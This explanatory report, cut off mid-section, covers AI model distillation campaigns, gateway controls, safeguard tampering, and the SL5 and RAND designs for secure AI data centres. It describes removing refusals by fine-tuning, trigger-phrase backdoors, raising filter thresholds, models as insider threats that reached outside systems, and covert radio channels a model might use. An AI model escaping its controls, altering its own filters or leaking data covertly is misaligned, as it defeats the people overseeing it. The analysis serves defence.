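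Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers more companies and much larger numbers.

| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | Copying reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering its own customers and saving some exchanges for training |
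| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Copying reasoning and answering some of its own customers |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning training data and copying hacking skills |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Turning its own users' conversations into training data |

Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the shell company's purpose is to collect conversations.

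The figures in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so they don't show which company copied fastest. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure for Alibaba is higher and covers some of the same weeks. The increase may mean that Alibaba copied more over the summer, that Anthropic traced more accounts to it, or both.

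### Resellers and redirected customers

The companies mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models in places where the developers don't offer it. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

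Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. This gave them realistic questions, so they didn't have to invent any. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests.

The customers didn't know that an American company was receiving their data. Anthropic describes a Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance camera data about one person. DeepSeek forwarded a request containing working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi sent Claude saved conversations that included the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of its users.

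### How Anthropic traced the requests

A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest an attempt to copy the model. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, apparently to spread the load.

To connect the accounts to a company, Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata, which is information about a request other than its text. Some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Other AI companies had seen some of the same groups on their own systems.

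Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it has not published the records behind them. It also has interests of its own, since the accused are competitors and it uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Others have made similar accusations. The US National Security Agency and other agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*), and OpenAI accused Moonshot three weeks later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusations make large-scale copying more believable, though none of the accusers is neutral.

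### How the accused replied

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5. The most specific reply came from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who answered sarcastically that Fable had come out on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who criticised the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

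Xian's argument is good evidence that Moonshot did not train K3 on Fable's answers from the start. It doesn't rule out a late round of training on them or address the millions of earlier exchanges with other Claude models. But Anthropic's September account gives Kratsios little support. According to that account, most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus, and the only attempt it describes to copy Fable was Zhipu's.

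Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that by 25 June Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng as calling the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's second disclosure. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the accusations about false identities and stolen cards.

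The Chinese commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (野生编辑部, 2026) argues that Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking the terms of service, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' data. The distinction also matters for security, because a company can prevent fake accounts without settling whether anyone may train on a model's answers.

### How much the copies gained

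The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, but not how much its models improved. Some exchanges never became training data, since Claude also answered customers, graded other models' work and helped with Alibaba's research. If an average exchange were 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens. That is little compared with the trillions of tokens in a large model's initial training, but a lot for the later stage when a model learns to reason and use tools.

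Anthropic says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning. It also says it has found in its own research that fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected can bring significant gains, but it gives no figures. Measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do for their own models. A benchmark score can't replace this test because it also reflects the company's own data, computing power and ideas.

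Copying Claude has probably helped, because distillation is a proven method and several companies put considerable effort into it. But nobody has shown publicly whether it saved them weeks or years, or how much of China's progress in AI depends on it.

### Controls at the gateway

The AI gateway is the main place to stop distillation, since every request passes through it and is tied to an account. Fences, encrypted memory and locked server rooms don't stop it, because someone copying the model this way receives only what any customer would.

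A rate limit is the simplest control. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account on average. With a limit of 200 requests per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 15,000 accounts to send the same traffic. Such a limit would also inconvenience programmers, whose AI agents can easily make hundreds of requests in a working day.

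Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests went through a network of 5,380 accounts. If they were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which almost any per-account limit would have allowed. To find such accounts, the gateway has to check for shared features such as payment cards, network addresses and similar requests. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend logging both requests and answers as a first step against distillation.

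Even a good detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones when fraud is rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 4,500 fraudulent and 9,950 honest accounts. Instead of banning them all, Anthropic can require the flagged users to prove their identity and ban only those who fail.

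Identity checks have gaps as well. Someone using a stolen API key avoids them because the key's owner has already passed. Anthropic also found an account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, so knowing who opened an account doesn't always reveal who is using it. A buyer of old transcripts, such as SenseTime, isn't checked because it never contacts Anthropic.

Changes to the model can make its answers less useful for copying. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less effective for training a student model than the full version. However, this also prevents honest customers from following the original reasoning when they want to check an answer.

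Safeguards against misuse can have the same effect. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. One developer's strict safeguards therefore achieve less if a similar model with weaker ones is available elsewhere.

### When safeguards stop working

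Anthropic can improve its filters and ban accounts only while Claude runs on machines that Anthropic or its partners control. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without the gateway, its filters or its logs, and doesn't need to defeat these safeguards because they are separate programs.

Refusals, by contrast, are part of what the model has learned, so they come with the stolen weights, but a thief can train them away. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that training on a single harmful request removed most refusals from 15 open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, complied with 13% of the harmful requests in a standard test before the training and 93% after it.

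These models were small enough to train on a few accelerators. Retraining a leading model would need more hardware, but a thief with enough to run it could probably manage a short round of further training. Trained refusals therefore offer little protection after a theft. The developer's physical security, encryption and egress limits have to prevent the theft, because the developer can't recall or update a stolen copy.

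A distilled model is usually a less complete copy, but it also lacks the original's filters. It inherits refusals only if its developer includes them in the training data, and a developer who wants a more obedient model can leave them out. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic has not published the experiment, but if the result holds, keeping dangerous subjects out of the copied exchanges is not enough to prevent the copy from becoming dangerous.

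The accused companies have their own safety measures, which vary. A copy may therefore have safeguards, but the original developer does not control them. If the copier publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model.

### Tampering with safeguards

An attacker with access to the developer's systems may prefer to change the model rather than steal it. Altered weights could make the model refuse harmful requests except those containing a certain phrase. Ordinary safety tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase. An attacker with access only to the training data can achieve a similar effect by poisoning it before training begins.

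Filter settings are an easier target than terabytes of model weights, because an attacker might only need to change one number in a settings file. For example, a filter might score each request from 0 to 1 for danger and block everything above 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would let most dangerous requests through, while the filter kept running and the model gave everyone else normal answers.

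The attacker could also be an AI system, since developers increasingly use agents for software and research work inside their own networks. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached outside systems, which is evidence that a model can be an insider threat. Developers therefore need to restrict a model's network access and permissions with controls that work even if the model misbehaves, and no model should be able to change its own filters.

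#### Signed models

Developers can sign models much as manufacturers sign firmware. After testing a model, the developer signs a checksum of the weights, and each server loads only weights that match it. The developer should sign the filters and their settings too, because the weights' signature doesn't cover them.

As with software packages, a signature doesn't help if the tampering happened before signing, for example through poisoned training data. It also can't detect changes made after loading, such as the memory errors GPUHammer causes, so a server still needs error-correcting memory and occasional checks while it runs. A signature doesn't protect against theft either, because a thief can remove the check.

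#### Controlled releases

The other half of the protection is controlling who can put a model into service. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person check permissions and the version, then give final approval before a model goes live. They worry about accidents as well as attacks, because a company can release the wrong version by mistake.

A careful release might work as follows. Engineers produce a new version and record which data and programs they used. A separate team tests that exact version, including its refusals and filters. Two people who didn't train the model then approve the signature, and the servers accept only signed versions. The company keeps the previous signed version so it can revert quickly. After the release, staff regularly send known harmful requests to the live service, which would reveal a changed filter threshold.

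Requiring full approval for every change slows down urgent fixes, so a company may want a faster route for changes that only make a filter stricter. Changes that loosen a filter or replace the weights should always need full approval. The record of training data also helps after an attack, because staff who find poisoned documents can use it to identify the models trained on them and withdraw only those.

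### Privacy against monitoring

A person or program has to examine what people ask in order to find misuse. Confidential inference hides all requests, including dangerous ones, from the company that runs the servers. The same conflict arises with zero data retention, where the provider deletes requests and answers after processing them.

Anthropic encountered this problem in biology. It reports that researchers linked to certain states evaded its controls, partly by abusing zero data retention. In 30 days of activity associated with institutions linked to those states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with possible military uses. It concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires keeping some data and checking who the users are.

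The example supports arguments both for and against keeping records. Anthropic needed records to find the few worrying projects, but it also had to examine the work of many scientists who were doing nothing wrong. Stored conversations are also a target for thieves, as Notion's customers learned from the Fireworks breach.

Running the filters inside the TEE, next to the model, partly resolves the conflict because they can block a request without any employee seeing it. If an attacker replaces a filter, the attestation changes and customers' software can refuse to connect.

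A filter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) works best when a single request is plainly dangerous. Distillation is harder to detect there because each request may look harmless, and the filter would have to compare requests from many accounts. The protected program could keep running counts for each account and release only a short alert, such as an account number and the type of misuse suspected. Each alert reveals a little about the customer, so the developer and its customers have to agree on what it may contain.

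Even if the text is encrypted, a provider can still see who pays, where requests come from, when they arrive and how many there are. Anthropic traced the February campaigns largely through this kind of information. Confidential inference would therefore make distillation harder to detect, but far from impossible. One person asking a few dangerous questions about a virus leaves no telling pattern in this information, so the provider depends much more on a filter that can read the request.

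A filter's errors are also harder to correct when it runs inside the TEE. Staff can't read a blocked request to check whether the filter was wrong unless the customer chooses to send them the text. A flawed filter may miss misuse for months without anyone noticing.

A provider could offer stricter secrecy to customers who accept stricter identity checks. It has less reason to read the conversations of a hospital or university that has proved its identity and takes responsibility for its staff than those of a new, anonymous account. This policy would favour established institutions over individuals with equally good reasons for privacy. A thief who stole an institution's access key would also get the same secrecy, unless the key worked only from the institution's own network.

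## Two designs for withstanding state attackers

Customers can copy some of a model's abilities through its public interface, however well the developer guards the weights. Two designs from 2026 prevent this by keeping the most valuable models away from the public. The draft SL5 standard describes sites where an AI developer could train models and use them in its own research. RAND's secure inference site would run a finished model for a small group of users, such as emergency services. Both designs aim for SL5, the level at which a site could plausibly stop the most capable states.

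### The attacker behind the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. About 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI developers, work on the technical side. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on 4 June but kept the version number. The draft now contains 43 controls.

Thiergart and colleagues assume RAND's strongest class of attacker, with 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. The attacker's skills are years ahead of anything public, and it can use access that a state has built up over decades. Such an attacker might steal the weights, poison the training data or sabotage the site, so the draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft. It also treats the developer's own AI models as possible insider threats, but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions.

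The draft is mainly for a developer whose models can do most AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to be worth more in the developer's own research than as a product, so the developer could afford to keep it offline. A company whose best model also brings in most of its revenue would find this much harder.

Version 0.1 focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds them to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls.

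### From the fence to the red zone

The outer layers are ordinary: a fence, guarded entrances and controlled areas inside the building. They give guards several chances to notice intruders before they reach a red zone, which is any area with equipment that can access protected information. A black zone has no network connection to that information. One building can contain both, for example with a canteen in the black zone and servers in the red zone. A researcher in a San Francisco office who needs the protected network has to work in a red zone in that office.

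Red zones follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that also muffles conversation. The rooms can have windows only if safety rules require them, and cameras, microphones and wireless devices have to stay outside. When an alarm sounds, guards have 15 minutes to respond if the protected material is locked away and five if it isn't. Running servers can't be locked away, so a data centre would presumably need the five-minute response.

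People enter through a vestibule with two doors that cannot be open at the same time. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and that person must prove their identity in more than one way before the inner door opens. This stops an intruder from following an employee in or using a borrowed badge.

At least two authorised people must be present in a red zone at all times. Only staff with the highest internal clearance may enter without an escort, and anyone else must be accompanied by one of them. This makes it harder for a technician to fit a device like the one in TEE.fail, but it takes a lot of staff. If a site needs 30 two-hour repairs a day and two cleared employees watch each one, the watching takes 120 staff-hours a day, or 15 eight-hour shifts. The site then has to give its highest clearance to more people, each of whom a foreign state could try to recruit.

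### Side channels and shielding

A side channel leaks information through a physical effect of computing, such as radio waves, changes in power use, or the time a calculation takes. Every chip and cable emits weak radio signals, and a skilled listener may work out part of a secret from them. Malicious software can also create such signals on purpose. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might use its hardware's radio emissions to communicate secretly.

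A supercomputer test reported by Alexakis and colleagues showed that power lines can also carry such a signal. At one bit a second, an attacker would need about 250,000 years to send 1 TB of weights, but just over four minutes to send a 256-bit encryption key. Shielding is therefore much more important for keys and short messages than for weights.

Red zones need their own power equipment to hide changes in demand, and metal shielding against radio signals. Racks that handle the protected models need a second shield that reduces radio signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power, though the Task Force has not settled whether every such rack needs the full reduction. The power equipment could be as difficult to provide as the shielding, because a large training site's demand can swing by tens of megawatts, far more than in the secure offices for which governments wrote these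 rules.

### The air-gapped network and its weight enclaves

The SL5 network can connect several offices and data centres, but it has no connection to the outside world. Before training data enters the network, it goes to a physically separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, and people review what the software flags.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current detector is reliable against a skilled attacker. Human review can't make up for this. If a detector flags only 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, reviewers still have a billion tokens to read, which would take one person about 25 working years at 250 words a minute. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, but they could easily miss a small amount of carefully poisoned text.

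The weights are kept in weight enclaves, which are separate, more tightly controlled parts of the network. Training, inference and research on a model's internal workings all take place inside these enclaves, and a physical limit restricts the data that can leave. Enclave computers run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature. Nobody can log in and try out new code, so a researcher who wants to measure something inside the model has to write the program elsewhere, submit it for testing and signing, and wait for the result.

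Outside the enclaves, code that a protected model writes for a research experiment is allowed to run on a confined machine with few permissions before anyone has fully reviewed it. The Task Force made this exception because automated research would be very slow if people had to approve every experiment.

Even if every program is signed, an attacker might be able to combine approved programs in a harmful way. For example, one program might copy data into temporary memory and another might send temporary memory to a log. Each is harmless alone, but together they could write the weights to the log. The accelerator could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order. Engineers could also merge the steps into one program and check that it never leaks data, but they would have to repeat the check after every change.

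### Five levels of staff

The draft assigns every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings someone to the protected models and the systems that guard them. SenL-1 covers ordinary office access. SenL-5 is for weight custodians, at least one of whom must help approve any operation on the weights.

Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. From SenL-3 upwards, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also report travel plans in advance, and at SenL-5 they accept further restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Security staff repeat the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitor people more closely at each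 higher level.

### Links between sites, and training that may have to stay in one

Traffic between SL5 sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. If each device has a 10% chance of having a flaw the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are vulnerable is 1%. Both devices must also pass Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment that includes protection against tampering.

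Weight enclaves must not connect directly to each other, even through these devices. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and data too large for the enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

This rule conflicts with ordinary training across several sites. The accelerators have to exchange gradients, and a full set contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. If a link is slow enough that stealing the weights would take a year, sending one full set of gradients would also take about a year. Compression doesn't help, because a thief can compress the weights too.

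Thiergart and colleagues suggest the daily exchange of disks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. A run that normally synchronises every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day. With one courier trip a day, each site would have to train alone for about a day between updates, and the separate copies of the model could drift apart.

Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long link safe enough to relax the rule. Until someone shows that they can, a developer that wants SL5 should plan to train each model at a single site. Doing so makes that site a more attractive target for sabotage.

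### RAND's simpler site

Because inference needs less flexibility than research, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) removes as much as possible from the site. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way links called data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check the programs that exchange data. It is meant for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

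Comer (of RAND) and Young described a very similar approach about four months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses the owner most needs to prevent, mapped the steps needed to run the data centre, and repeatedly cut whatever was unnecessary. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose computers brings limited benefits, and chose purpose-built equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and very few people on site.

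Keeping software unchanged between planned releases prevents much of what went wrong at AI gateways in 2026. A site that never downloads a package can't install a malicious version of LiteLLM. But it also can't install a quick fix, so any flaw in the original software remains until the next planned release.

A site that accepts delays can run with few people. Suppose it has 1,000 servers, 5% of which fail each year, and technicians visit four times a year. About 12 servers will be out of service by each visit. The owner can install a few spare servers and leave the broken ones alone until the next visit, which is far safer than daily visits by repair staff. Users may have to wait when the site is busy or closed for an inspection.

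### One request in, one answer out

Suppose an emergency service asks about a chemical leak after a train crash. With these components, the request could travel as follows:

1. An official types the question into a terminal that accepts only plain text of limited length.
2. A checking machine confirms the format, records the request, and rejects everything else.
3. The request crosses a data diode. This can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outer end and only a receiver at the inner end, so nothing can travel back. The inner machine can't confirm that the message arrived, so the outer machine sends several copies with a checksum.
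4. The model generates an answer inside the protected area.
5. A separate machine checks the answer's format and length and holds it back if the site has reached its limit on outgoing data.
6. The answer crosses another diode, which points outwards, and reaches the official a few minutes after the question.

Each diode lets data travel in only one direction but doesn't check its content. A malicious prompt can still come in, and stolen data can still leave inside an answer. An attacker who had planted software at the site could use the two diodes to communicate with it, sending commands as prompts and receiving data as answers.

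The low volume makes stealing the weights this way almost pointless. If the site sends 1,000 answers a day of 2 kB each, stealing 1 TB of weights would take about 1,370 years, or about 86 years with 16-fold compression. An encryption key would still fit in one answer, so the machine that checks outgoing answers has to work correctly every time.

### Whether the proofs are practical

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Another program checks each step of the proof. For the machine that receives requests, engineers might prove that no message can make it write outside its own memory.

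In June 2026, RAND researchers examined whether such methods could meaningfully secure the systems AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The main obstacle used to be labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one specialist with ordinary AI subscriptions took five weeks to build a verified system extending from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The specialist doesn't claim that others could repeat this, and knowing what to prove still takes expertise.

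Formal verification is already in commercial use too. Amazon has proved key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine correct (Parno, 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*). The engine helps keep AWS customers' virtual machines apart.

Work on the software that serves AI models is at an earlier stage. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, has recently begun to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. Its aims include preventing data from leaking between customers on a shared GPU. RAND has paid for a trial on about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. Galois' *High Voltage* explains that two companies will try to verify the lines that set up a connection and will document what stopped them if they fail.

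The 1,200 lines are few compared with the software at a leading AI laboratory, which can run to billions of lines. RAND's site needs proofs mainly for small programs that rarely change, and such proofs look practical now. Proving a whole training system correct would be far harder, because researchers change it every day. A data centre built to the SL5 draft could still use proofs for a few important parts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying the network equipment that caps outgoing data, so that an attacker could not exceed the cap through a software flaw.

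A proof guarantees only what its specification states, and only if its assumptions about the hardware hold. Anthropic's results, for example, apply to single-threaded test programs and to inputs up to a set size. A program with a correct proof can still fail if an attack like GPUHammer flips a bit in its memory, and a proof that a program never crashes does not cover the radio signals its processor emits.

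### How the two designs compare

| | SL5 draft | RAND's inference site |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Training, research and internal use of the most capable models | Running a finished model for a few important users |
| Staff on site | Cleared custodians in pairs, plus researchers in shielded offices | As few as possible |
| Speed for users | Fast for ordinary experiments, slow for new code that touches the weights | Users accept delays and interruptions |
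| Software changes | Frequent, with testing and signing inside enclaves | Rare, planned releases |
| Outside connections | None | One-way links for requests and answers |
| Expected timing | 2028 or 2029 | Construction possible with existing technology |

RAND's site should cost less because it can be small, without the huge clusters used for training, although custom equipment would reduce the saving. Nevo, the first author of the 2024 RAND report that defined the security levels, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government start with small inference sites and then build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars.

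A developer could use both designs, training a model at an SL5 site and then sending a finished copy to a RAND-style site for the government. Nevo suggests that a small site could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. Neither design would suit a public chatbot, which has to answer millions of users quickly and be updated often.

I would build the inference site first.

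Engineers could test the diodes, shielding and staffing rules there, where a mistake would be far less serious than at a full training site.

### The cost in research speed

Strict separation slows the work that makes a laboratory successful. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the draft's lead author, acknowledges that the extreme secrecy of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Leading engineers also don't want to move to a remote desert site. A company that accepts these losses on its own may fall behind its competitors.

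The Task Force proposes preparing now and adopting the full protection later. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo makes the same argument and adds that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow anyone down.

This answers only part of the objection. Shielded buildings and special chips cost money years before anyone needs them, and a company under pressure may never make the switch. Six months is also a long time to leave a valuable model less protected, because a theft of its weights can't be undone. The company would need to decide to switch well before its model becomes dangerous, when the case for slowing down is weakest.

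### The limits of private vetting

A company can check court records and interview former colleagues, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but doubt it is enough. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely an employer can monitor staff.

They suggest that companies seek government help through classified contracts or new laws. But Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Nevo recommends a faster process designed for AI and notes that the US already has special vetting rules for nuclear sites. Until such a process exists, the two-person rule protects the weights better than any vetting questionnaire, because it still works when vetting has missed one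 spy.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its red zones. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, but an outside inspector would be more convincing.

### Accelerators that fall short

The draft requires accelerators that keep their data secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or attacks the chip physically. The accelerator itself has to control which parts of its memory the server can read, check the signature on every program, and detect tampering. It might also erase its secrets when someone tries to open it.

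Current products don't do all of this. Blackwell still depends on the main processor, and Nvidia, like Intel and AMD, doesn't promise to stop physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that an accelerator can protect its memory without trusting the main processor, but it isn't a product that laboratories can buy in large numbers.

Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to negotiate with chip makers while new chips are being designed, because nobody can add these features after manufacture. Guards and locked racks can compensate in the meantime, but then a corrupt custodian faces one less barrier.

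### Whether any site can hold out

Some of RAND's experts think a determined state will always get through. Neither design has yet disproved this, because nobody has built and tested a complete site. The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems every three months in realistic exercises, which would provide much better evidence than a checklist.

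In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that no containment could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment would give people time to find better solutions. She also said good security would at least make attacks require far more resources. Making attacks more demanding is a reasonable aim against theft, since a state with a limited number of spies and secret hacking techniques may choose an easier target.

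The argument is weaker for sabotage. Shielded walls and signed code wouldn't have protected the Amazon sites in the Gulf from drones, and an attacker who can't get in can still cut the power. RAND's design puts confidentiality and integrity ahead of uninterrupted service. A government that relies on such a site in an emergency would need a second one far away.

### The levels laboratories have reached

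No laboratory publishes an independently checked security level. Drawing on her own contacts with the companies, Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few possibly working on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. Some have tightened their security since, so the estimate is probably too low for at least a few.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and will probably not do so before AI can automate AI research. Nevo goes further, writing that no facility, existing or planned, could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. Consistent with this, Anthropic excludes attacks by such states from the scope of its ASL-3 protections.

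### What the December cryptography statement means for encrypted links

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers, and both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

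The announcement shows a gap in the rule about paired encryption devices. Two suppliers are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, but they may well use the same algorithm. If that algorithm is mathematically weak, both devices fail together, and the 1% chance in the earlier example rises towards the chance that the algorithm is broken. FIPS validation wouldn't help, because it checks that a device uses approved algorithms correctly, and neither would a proof that the code follows its specification.

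An SL5 site should therefore require the two devices to use different mathematics as well as different suppliers. One could use a post-quantum method to agree on keys, and the other could use secret keys that couriers deliver. The change is urgent for any link that carries long-lived secrets, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a method becomes available, even if the site has replaced the algorithm by then.

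Digital signatures may need replacing too. If the weaknesses affect a signature algorithm, an attacker might be able to forge approval for malicious code in a weight enclave. Physical measures such as a data diode and a hardware limit on outgoing data work whether or not the encryption is sound, which is a good reason to keep the weights off long-distance links even after the switch to new algorithms.

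## NIST's draft guideline and the rules for AI data centres

The SL5 draft is a private group's proposal that no developer has to follow. NIST has begun drafting a US government guideline, which is also voluntary and much less demanding. The binding rules for AI companies come mainly from the European Union, California, and the US departments that license chip exports and buy for the military.

### From the AI Action Plan to the July draft

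The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, made data-centre construction a national security priority (American Security Project, *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*, 2026) and called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST published on 27 July 2026, is a first step towards those standards. The comment period closed on 25 September, and NIST has to consider the comments before it issues a final version or a second draft. Until then, its existing guidance stays in effect.

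Guo and Tomlinson make six recommendations. The first is that operators should monitor the AI gateway closely and equip it to handle heavy traffic. They also recommend keeping records of who used each dataset and each model version. These records help staff spot unusual access and give auditors evidence that the company follows privacy law.

The third recommendation is zero trust, a design in which every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the company's network. The draft pairs this with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. The draft goes too far in claiming that zero trust prevents the theft of a model even after an attacker has taken over one component. An intruder with the credentials of someone allowed to copy the weights would pass every check, as the attacker who read Uber's data did with Fireworks' credentials.

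The fourth recommendation is to require human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. The fifth is to build training systems that survive faults. With dynamic replay, for example, the remaining servers recompute only the part of a training step that a failed server lost, so the run doesn't have to return to its last checkpoint. The last is to plan security and continuous testing from the start, because adding them later costs more.

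The draft contains almost no numbers. For instance, it mentions that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but it doesn't suggest a limit. An operator therefore can't pass or fail it, and Guo and Tomlinson present it only as a foundation for later guidelines.

NIST has left everything outside the computing environment, including the building, its power supply, staff and suppliers, to a related project. This weakens some of its advice. For example, TEE.fail showed that confidential computing depends on guards, which are outside the draft's scope.

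Voluntary NIST guidance can become compulsory through contracts. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that federal contractors already have to apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The final guideline could become compulsory in the same way. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but assigns most of the work to operators.

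### Where general standards fit AI training badly

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compares common security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train leading models. It covers NIST's main frameworks, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, an audit scheme that many cloud customers ask for. It finds that these work well in the ordinary data centres they were written for and that many of their controls remain essential, but that they leave gaps where a training cluster works differently from an office network.

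#### Monitoring very fast traffic

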